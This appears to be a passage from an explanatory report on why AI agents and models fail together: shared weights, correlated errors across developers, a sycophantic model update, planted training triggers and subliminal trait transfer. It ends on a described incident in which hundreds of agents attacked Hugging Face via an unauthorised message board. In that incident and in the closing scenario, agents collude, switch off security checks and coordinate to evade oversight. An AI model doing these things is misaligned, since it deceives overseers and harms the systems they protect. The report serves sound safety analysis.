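When ρ is one eleventh, the effective number is 10 for 100 copies, about 11 for 1,000, and still just under 11 for a million. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 11 here, so nearly all the benefit of averaging comes from the first hundred copies.

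The number 11 describes how uncertain the company should be about the total before it knows whether the model is flawed. If the company wants to measure this particular model's failure rate, 1,000 separate tasks still give it 1,000 useful observations. But even a million copies of one model provide little evidence about how often models trained this way have flaws.

The effective number also doesn't describe the worst case. A third model could have the same average failure rate of 1%, ρ of one eleventh and effective number of 11, but a different pattern of failures. About nine of its 1,000 copies normally fail, but roughly one time in 1,090, all 1,000 fail together. If a catastrophe requires a few dozen failures at once, the possibly flawed model is far more dangerous, because it produces about 100 failures one time in ten. If a catastrophe requires every writer and every reviewer to fail,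 the third model is much more likely to cause it. A safety analysis that includes ρ should therefore also include the number of copies expected to fail in the worst cases.

### Independent compared with what?

Measuring correlation requires a baseline, because joint failures are excessive only relative to an expected number. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of baseline can decide the result. They show that estimates of "monoculture", the tendency of separately trained AI models to agree more than they should, can almost disappear when the analyst chooses a different but reasonable baseline.

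A common baseline uses only each model's accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should agree about whether a question gets a right answer with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 68% of questions. Suppose instead that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model independently gets 60% of the rest right. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they now agree 76% of the time. This is more than the simple baseline of 68%, but exactly what a baseline that accounts for question difficulty would give for independent models.

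The extra eight percentage points are twice the variance of difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, because that variance is added once to the chance that both models are right and once to the chance that both are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee counted the variance as dependence, but under a baseline that includes difficulty, it is part of the agreement expected from independent models. The two calculations are compatible, but an analyst who used the word "independent" in both senses would seem to reach opposite conclusions.

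Jo and colleagues tested how much question difficulty accounts for the excess correlation between models. They used 72 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 451 models' answers to 11,994 harder ones, and applied a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess correlation shrank greatly, and in some cases it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

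Jo and colleagues prove that a still more flexible baseline can remove any correlation. For any pattern of joint answers, some set of hidden properties of the questions makes the models look independent. The hidden property of each question can be the complete list of which models get it right. That list fixes every model's result, so no correlation remains once it is taken into account. A baseline this flexible is useless, because it would also make 27 programs with the same bug look independent.

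The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Analysts can't observe a question's difficulty directly, so they infer it from which questions the models get wrong. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation looked like noise, because the method treated the questions these models all missed as simply hard. As they added other companies' models, some of those questions turned out to be easy for the new models, and the correlation among OpenAI's models became visible. The same thing happened with 40 simple income-prediction programs of one type.

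A lack of excess correlation may mean that the models are independent, or that they are all so alike that comparing them does not reveal it. Jo and colleagues could not tell which was true of the 72 models. For the 451, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers better than subject matter, and concluded that some monoculture was real. They advise analysts to justify their baseline and choice of models, repeat the calculation with other reasonable baselines, and look for an explanation when the results disagree.

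Their argument changes how to interpret agreement, but not how often models fail together. Knight and Leveson had already pointed out that in operation it does not matter why programs fail on the same input, only that they do. A company that wants to know how much protection a second reviewer adds should measure the plain co-failure rate on tasks like its own. This rate is the share of inputs on which every model in the group is wrong. If the reviewer misses a dangerous change because that kind of change is hard for all models, the change still goes live.

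The baseline matters more when the company is deciding how to respond to a high co-failure rate. If the excess correlation disappears once the company accounts for task difficulty, and the comparison includes truly different models, replacing the reviewer with another existing model will probably not help much. The company would do better to send the hard cases to a person or forbid agents to attempt them. If excess correlation remains between models from the same developer, a reviewer from another developer is worth trying.

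## Why copies of the same model fail together

A company can measure how often its coding agents fail together to learn how much protection a second agent adds, but the remedy depends on why they fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) names only three things that make one agent differ from another: its context, its scaffolding (the software that runs the model and gives it tools) and the underlying model. Copies that share any of these can fail together as a result. A shared environment, or an update that reaches all the copies at once, can also make them fail together.

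### The same weights

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) directly tested the effect of sharing a model. Two agents worked on each mission, the first handing its work to the second. Fixed rules scored the results, so the blind spots of an AI judge could not create a correlation. When both agents ran the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. The odds of one agent failing were about 780 times higher if the other had failed.

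The correlation between the two agents' failures was 0.916. If every pair of copies were that strongly correlated, a thousand copies would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent agents, according to the formula for the effective number.

In a handoff, though, the second agent might fail because it has the same weights as the first or because it received bad work. The researchers replaced one agent's model and kept the rest of the design the same. The association fell significantly in the handoff and in two other arrangements of agents, so sharing a model accounts for at least part of it. The 90% figure comes from one small model in one arrangement, so it would be a mistake to apply it to frontier models.

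Shared blind spots do the most damage when one copy reviews another's work. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some agents wrote code and a panel of others reviewed it over several rounds. These teams reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half, but certain flaws became more common from round toround. The writing agent kept introducing them while the reviewers became overconfident. After judging the code ready to deploy, the panel kept missing flaws that the writer later reintroduced. A company that tracked only the total would see an improvement, even as the remaining flaws became easier for an attacker to predict.

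If copies fail together because they share weights, a company has to give them different weights, either by using another model or by further training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) asked whether a cheaper change would be enough, such as giving each copy a different personality or set of ethical principles. Most companies have little reason to try either approach. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that making agents different costs money and gives up the predictability and easier maintenance of a standard setup.

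### How much of an error repeats

Copies with the same weights still draw their tokens at random, so some of their errors are one-offs. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how large that part is. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and it tends to recur from run to run. Variance measures how far individual runs scatter around that average. Statisticians normally use this split to compare models they have trained several times. Hägele and colleagues applied it to repeated runs of one fixed model, and a company running many copies of a model is in the same situation.

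The split between bias and variance shows how often copies fail together. In the coding tasks, a program either passes or fails a given test. If a copy fails the test with probability θ, its expected squared error is θ, which is the sum of a squared bias of θ² and a variance of θ(1 − θ). The probability that two copies both fail the test is also θ², so bias's share of the total error is the chance that a second copy fails a test that the first has failed. If variance makes up 60% of the error, the second copy repeats a failure 40% of the time. This interpretation is only approximate for multiple-choice questions, because the researchers mainly used a different measure of error for them.

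The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty might have explained this, since harder tasks tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared runs on the same task. The longer runs again had a clearly larger share of variance, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were no more consistent, and possibly less so.

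This is partly good news for a company with 1,000 agents, because on long tasks a second copy is less likely to repeat the first one's error. But joint failures may still become more common, because the model fails far more often on long tasks. In an invented example, a model fails 10% of tests on short tasks, with variance making up 20% of the error, and 50% of tests on long tasks, with variance making up 40%. Two copies then both fail 8% of the tests on short tasks and 30% on long ones.

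Averaging several answers reduces their variance but not their bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change. At that rate, averaging 32 answers would remove about 97% of the variance. Actions are also hard to average. An agent that has deleted a table of customer records cannot then combine that choice with 31 others.

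Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes from 2025 models on tasks where they believe training had aimed at roughly the right thing. They worry that if training rewards the wrong thing, bias (consistent error) would dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore a good reason not to assume that ordinary mistakes are part of a plan, but they offer much less reassurance about a model that has learned a bad goal.

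### Thirty agents and one branch name

Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that they often act alike in situations where different people would act in many different ways.

In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running the same model started building a computer game at the same time. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. Over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by calculating paths of light) or a compiler that can compile its own code. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

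The name "mvp-game-loop" causes trouble only because 17 other agents also picked it, so no test of a single agent would reveal the problem. A co-failure rate wouldn't reveal it either, because that rate counts wrong answers and the name isn't wrong. A company also has to look for decisions that are fine when one agent makes them but harmful when hundreds do.

Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than these did, because their different backgrounds will give them different contexts and they presumably will not all be Claude. It still expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would. That seems likely, but Anthropic reports striking examples rather than a rate across all its experiments, and it gives no figures for people in the same position.

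The two sets of results are probably compatible. An agent names its branch and chooses its project near the start, when every copy has nearly the same context. The variance that Hägele and colleagues measured grows over a long run, perhaps because each random draw changes the context for the next one. If so, copies are most alike in their first few decisions and diverge later, although neither study tested this. A company could then get some variety with little effort by starting its agents at different times, so that each can see what the earlier ones chose.

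### Instructions and surrounding software

If a company mistakenly tells all its agents that changes to a certain folder need no review, every agent may skip the review, whichever model it runs. This common cause of failure is the easiest to remove, because someone only has to write different instructions or set different permissions.

Different instructions sometimes help. In He and Yu's prototype, much of the improvement came from giving the validators specialist roles. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams, one specified the teams, and one put a single agent in charge as chief executive, but the games were bad in all three versions. Instructions can direct a copy's attention to something it would otherwise overlook, but they probably can't supply skill or taste that the weights lack.

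### A shared environment

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

When a system is quiet, a single agent can reasonably ask often to get its job processed. This fails when every agent does it, and replacing some of the agents with another model might not help, because any agent losing its place in the queue has a reason to ask more often. Limiting how often each agent may ask would address the problem directly. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

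Insurers have a related problem because a single event may produce thousands of claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes a single point of failure, such as a model provider that many businesses depend on, from correlated losses, which occur when one outside trigger hits separate deployments. Its third category is harm that emerges from interactions between agents. If the provider goes offline, all 1,000 coding agents stop even though none of them has a flaw. The company needs a second provider to guard against such an outage, but that would not help with the flooded queue.

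### An update that reached everyone

OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

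At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many conversations the update changed.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

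A flaw shared by every copy should show up in a trial with a small number of users, but OpenAI ran such a trial and didn't catch this one. The users seemed to like the new version, and none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it on the strength of the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision.

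A gradual release therefore keeps a fault from reaching every copy only if somebody measures the right thing in the early stages. Even if nobody does, it limits the damage. If OpenAI had kept nine users in ten on the old version over that weekend, about a tenth as many people would have received the sycophantic one. Central control also helped with the repair, because OpenAI could reduce the problem everywhere at once with a single change to the system prompt.

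### A trigger planted in training

A planted trigger can make many copies fail together only if they share the flaw in their weights and the trigger appears in all their contexts. In the 2025 study of planted documents, the trigger was a particular phrase. Typing such a phrase into one conversation affects one copy, but an attacker who puts it in a code library that all 1,000 agents read can make them all fail on a day the attacker chooses.

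Varied contexts make it less likely that every copy encounters the trigger at once, but they also give the trigger more chances to appear somewhere. If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of encountering it on a given day, at least one of the 1,000 agents will encounter it about one day in ten. If the company knew the trigger phrase, it could filter it out of the contexts. Otherwise, the company needs a model without the flaw, which may be hard to find if the attacker has planted the same material where several developers collect their training data.

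### Traits that pass between related models

A company's reviewer may not be independent if it is the same model that the company's coding agents use, trained further on examples of their past work. One reason is a phenomenon that researchers call subliminal learning.

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. They trained a "student", which started from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the owl.

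The proposed explanation is that the student and teacher started from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves its weights roughly toward the teacher's, which can also give it the teacher's liking for owls. In a model with different starting weights, learning the numbers need not have the same effect.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student have to share. They used small models with 160 million weights whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

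| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. The effect therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but in these models it was usually far weaker without them. In a second family of models, transfer was also strongest when teacher and student were the same model, but sharing only the starting weights helped no more than sharing only the training data.

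*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why traits pass less reliably between different models than between copies of the same one. It treats a trait as a direction in the model's internal activity and finds that the part of this direction that affects unrelated text, such as numbers, is specific to the model.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the training method matters a great deal but reject that conclusion. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student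 with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights had all been trained. But they found that training all the weights could also transfer the trait with far more data, and Tang and colleagues saw transfer with full training too, so calling the effect an artifact seems too strong.

Nief and colleagues also found that a trait can depend on a single line of context. They trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt saying the student was ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The figure was 13% with no system prompt and 0.9% with a prompt saying it was Qwen. Copies of this student given different prompts would behave differently despite their identical weights, and a company that tested them under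 only one prompt could easily miss the trait.

Subliminal learning happens during training, so agents do not pick up traits this way just by reading each other's messages. The traits in these experiments were also preferences, mostly for animals, and no one has tested whether a tendency to overlook a certain security flaw would pass to a reviewer in the same way. Until someone does, a company that wants an independent reviewer should start from a different base model and avoid training it on work by the company's own agents. Checking the training examples for anything suspicious is not enough, because the number lists would pass any such check.

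### What nobody has measured

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that only well-funded developers can afford to train the best models. Many agents will therefore probably run on a few similar models and share their failures, security weaknesses and biases. Overlapping training data and training on other models' output could make this worse. Among other protections, they suggest using more varied models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually.

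According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists correlated failure among agents with the same base model as a known concern. More generally, the report finds a lack of evidence on how to measure the severity and prevalence of emerging risks.

The most useful missing number is how often copies of a current frontier model fail together on ordinary work. Anthropic expects different contexts to add variety, but does not estimate how much. It is also unclear how much each cause contributes to joint failures. Two agents may approve the same dangerous change because they share weights, instructions or a misleading document, and a single co-failure rate does not distinguish these causes. A company could separate them by giving pairs of agents the same flawed changes to review and varying one thing at a time between them, first the instructions, then the earlier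 history in their contexts, then the model.

That would cover only the company's own agents. A flaw in a popular model may cause one small failure in each of a thousand businesses, none of which has any reason to suspect a common cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that detecting failures that compound across many deployments will take measures that no party can carry out alone.

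## Why different models fail together too

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so combining them gives less protection than the number of developers suggests. This limits how much it helps to switch to another developer's model when a reviewer misses dangerous changes because it runs the same model as the agents that wrote them. It also weakens the agreement protocols for seven replicas, which need at least four models with separate flaws to survive the failure of one model.

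### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average across pairs, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. In a smaller dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors were also strongly correlated.

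Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because a question may have one wrong answer that tempts anyone who doesn't know the right one. Still, some pairs agreed much more than others, and Kim and colleagues could partly explain why. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and a shared base architecture added about 8. On Helm, a shared company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often.

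A company that wants both the best writer and the best reviewer may end up with two models that tend to make the same mistakes. The more accurate reviewer may still be the right choice, because it is wrong less often. In an invented example, the writer makes a mistake on 10% of tasks. A weak reviewer gets half of those tasks wrong and repeats the writer's mistake in 40% of those cases, so it misses the shared mistake on 2% of all tasks. A strong reviewer gets only a fifth of them wrong but repeats the writer's mistake in 70% of those cases, so it misses the shared mistake on 1.4% of all tasks.

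Models with different names and developers can still make nearly identical mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

The researchers also used models as judges, grading other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A company that uses an AI judge to measure its agents' error rate would therefore get too low a figure, and the judge would miss the same errors if it also reviewed the agents' work.

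### Monoculture in the model market

When many organisations make decisions with the same or similar models, researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Kim and colleagues simulated it with the résumé ratings. In one version, 20 firms advertise the same job, and each interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. If all 20 used one model, they would pick the same quarter and 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none.

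Using different models therefore removed most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but far more remained than if the decisions had been independent. Some of the remaining exclusion is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should fail everywhere. The same applies to code review. If a thousand companies use reviewers that share a blind spot, a malicious change that gets past one reviewer has a good chance of getting past the others, even if the reviewers come from several developers.

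Buyers have little reason to prevent this. In a version of the simulation where each firm could hire only one person, the firms together hired the best applicants when they used the latest models, even though those models were more alike than a random selection of models. Greater accuracy helped the firms more than diversity would have. If companies choose models the same way, the market will converge on a few similar ones without anyone planning it.

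### Three forecasters

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether models from three developers make independent forecasting errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. By the formula for the effective number, three forecasters with an average correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

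The questions were resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. To test for this, Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. The average correlation on the remaining 414 was 0.78, so the flagged questions did not produce the result. This test does not detect answers that only one model had seen, but such a leak would probably make the models' errors less alike.

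More seriously, the measure counts shared bad luck as shared error. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make the same error on every toss, though neither is biased. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that no forecaster could have predicted. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions.

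Bad luck can't be the whole explanation, because the Metaculus community had a much lower average squared error on the same questions (0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models). All three models also leaned towards "yes". They therefore shared avoidable errors, but the correlation doesn't show how many.

### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs say how much one extra model helps, but they can mislead a company that combines many. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) starts instead from the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which every model in the group is wrong. Call it c. Suppose a system always passes on the answer of one of its members. It might choose that answer by majority vote, by sending each question to the model that seems best suited, or by asking an expensive model only when a cheap one is unsure. When every member is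 wrong, every available answer is wrong. The system's accuracy therefore cannot exceed

1 − c.

Two groups of models can look identical pair by pair but have quite different values of c. The table adapts an example from one of Chen's proofs. It has four equally common yes-or-no questions and two groups of three models, labelled A, B and C in each group.

| Question | Models wrong in group X | Models wrong in group Y |
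|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as they would be if their errors were independent. Yet the three models in group X are never all wrong on the same question, while those in group Y are all wrong on a quarter of the questions. An analyst who looked only at pairs would find no correlation in either group and expect all three models to fail together on an eighth of the questions.

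The ceiling on accuracy is 100% for group X and 75% for group Y. A majority vote reaches the ceiling in group Y but gets only 25% right in group X, where two wrong models outvote the right one on three questions out of four. So a low co-failure rate means only that at least one model in the group usually has the right answer, and the system still has to identify which one.

Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem in MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They did so on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. A simpler prediction from the average correlation was close to the observed rate for small random groups of these models, but it underestimated the rate by more as the groups grew.

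Chen's explanation is that some problems defeat every model at once. If a share π of problems does so, and on the rest each model errs independently with probability a, then m models all fail on a share

π + (1 − π)aᵐ

of the problems. Like the common cause in the beta-factor model, π stays the same however many models the company adds, and no figure calculated from pairs can identify it.

The 5.2% depends on 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few faulty answer keys would noticeably change the estimate. Stronger models may solve some of the 17, since Chen left out variants built specifically for extended reasoning and the best single model solved only 83.6% of the problems. The gap between the observed and predicted rates is more likely to last than either number, because it will exist wherever some problems are hard for every model.

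Whether different models all fail the same question depends on how the test asks it. In one test, 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, and every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Chen then removed the answer options and gave the same questions to 18 models. All 18 failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. A panel of AI judges marked the answers, and that share ranged from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how many judges had to accept an answer.

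Luck probably explains why models rarely all fail the same multiple-choice question. If 18 models guess at random among four options, at least one of them is right more than 99% of the time. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide the failures that matter most to a company whose agents write code, because those agents have to write a change rather than pick one from a list. On a set of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same five (7.9%). Chen kept only problems with a known solution that passed the grader, so broken tests probably don't explain these failures.

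The ceiling applies only to systems that must return an answer from one of their models, not to those that can stop and ask a person. But these systems usually ask when their models disagree, so they can miss a mistake that all the models make.

### Training models to err differently

Shared errors limit what any combination of models can do, so developers might try to train models whose errors differ. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) work out how far this can succeed when all the training examples come from a single dataset. They consider k models that each sort cases into two classes, and ask how likely all k are to get a particular case wrong. If each model had its own independent dataset and a probability q of getting that case wrong, all k would get it wrong with probability qᵏ. They aim to get close to this with one dataset while keeping every model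 accurate.

Cohen and colleagues show that whether training more models helps depends on where the errors come from. Some errors come from gaps in the training data. If a rare kind of case makes up a share p of all cases, a dataset of 1/p examples will contain none of them about 37% of the time. All k models may then get such a case wrong, because nothing in their training data distinguishes it. Training more models on the same data doesn't help. A dataset t times as large misses the rare cases with a probability of about e⁻ᵗ, so reducing the risk to one in 1,000 takes about seven times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no learning method can avoid an increase of this order.

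Other errors come from the learning method's random choices. If a case goes wrong only under some of those choices, retraining with new ones may produce a model that gets it right. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for "pointwise replicable" methods. When such a method repeats its random choices on a fresh dataset, it gives the same answer on any particular case with probability at least 1 − ρ.

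That sounds like a way to produce identical models. But if the answer hardly depends on which dataset the method saw, it must depend on the random choices, so new choices give the next model a fresh chance of being right. Provided q is below one half, the probability that all k models get the case wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the datasets the method might have received. With q = 5% and ρ = 1%, for at least nine in ten datasets, three models would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time.

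The bound shrinks quickly as k grows, but replicable methods need a lot of data. For a few models, Cohen and colleagues think it is more practical to collect k times as much data and train each model on a separate part.

These theorems describe an idealised setting in which the training examples are drawn independently from one fixed source and the models are then used on examples from the same source. They cover two-class decisions, not generated text, and Cohen and colleagues leave models that share pretrained components to future work. The theorems therefore apply to frontier models only by analogy. The analogy is discouraging because developers all train on large parts of the same public internet and can't easily give each model a separate part of the data. If the internet contains almost no examples of some security flaw, reviewer models bought from five developers will probably all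 fail to recognise it.

### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

A developer can also look for diversity in its methods instead of its models. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that one still works when another fails. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the ten are no better than one. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause common to all ten, as in the beta-factor example, all ten fail together about 1% of the time.

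*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines which AI alignment techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the AI-feedback version replaces those people with another AI. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor teaches a stronger model. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the internal activity that represents concepts such as honesty. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs and trains a better AI on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

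| Condition | Techniques that it may defeat |
|---|---|
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
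| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| Developers will not accept the cost or lost performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to companies' current training methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer that used all three could truthfully claim three layers of protection, yet a model that had learned early to fake good behaviour might get past all three. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general system that anyone has trained with debate.

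The table records the judgement of two researchers, Dung and Mai, rather than measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in their discussion that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. A list of shared weaknesses also doesn't show how likely each condition is, and five shared weaknesses that almost never arise would matter less than one that arises often.

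Their analysis leaves out monitoring and testing, which may fail under different conditions from training. Whether monitoring does depends on what the monitors run on. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a system with three safety layers and warns that if all three rely on the same model, it can make them all fail at once.

### How much diversity buys

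In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) come closest to quantifying the benefit of choosing different models. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts many times, then compressed each pair of models' answers together, as in a zip file. If compressing them together saves a lot of space, the two models write in similar patterns. The researchers then checked whether this similarity predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks.

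Pairs of models with more similar patterns agreed somewhat more on wrong answers. On a scale where zero is chance and one is the maximum, this agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference on its own, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. The link with compression went in the same direction on all ten benchmarks, but only four results were clear enough to rule out no effect. The scale also treats agreement on a wrong answer that nearly all models tend to choose as partly due to chance, so it understates the errors that all the models share.

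In Chen's results on one hard benchmark, the errors in repeated answers from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the effective-number formula, even with an unlimited supply, copies of the best model would be worth about 1.25 independent models, and different models about 2.4.

Three different models were only 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average than three answers from the best one. The gain on MATH-500 was 2.0 points, which could be chance. Chen also tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models, regardless of quality. On hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones.

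On this evidence, well-chosen different models reduce shared errors by about half. That is useful, but far less than independent failures would give. If two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous changes and fail independently, adding the second reduces the number that get through by a factor of 100. A company should not put a figure like that in a safety case just because its reviewers come from different developers.

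Even measuring the co-failure rate on its own tasks would give the company limited protection against an attacker. If three reviewer models all miss the same 5% of dangerous changes, an attacker who can test changes on those models needs about 20 attempts on average to find one that passes.

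## Correlated action and coordinated action: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Copies of a model can fail together without coordinating, as when they all miss the same bug. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents at OpenAI attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, using an unauthorised message board to divide up the work. Hundreds of agents can do the same thing for quite different reasons, even when it looks like a conspiracy, and a defence that works against one of those reasons may do nothing about another.

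### Four ways to act alike

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 coding agents switch off the same security check one afternoon. The simplest explanation is a common response, in which each agent runs into the same obstacle and reacts the same way, much as 18 agents once chose the same branch name. The agents don't need to know about each other for this to happen.

Another explanation is mutual prediction. An agent might switch off the check only because it expects the other copies to do the same, which would make its own change less conspicuous. The copies don't need to exchange messages. Each can predict the others unusually well by working out what it would do in their position.

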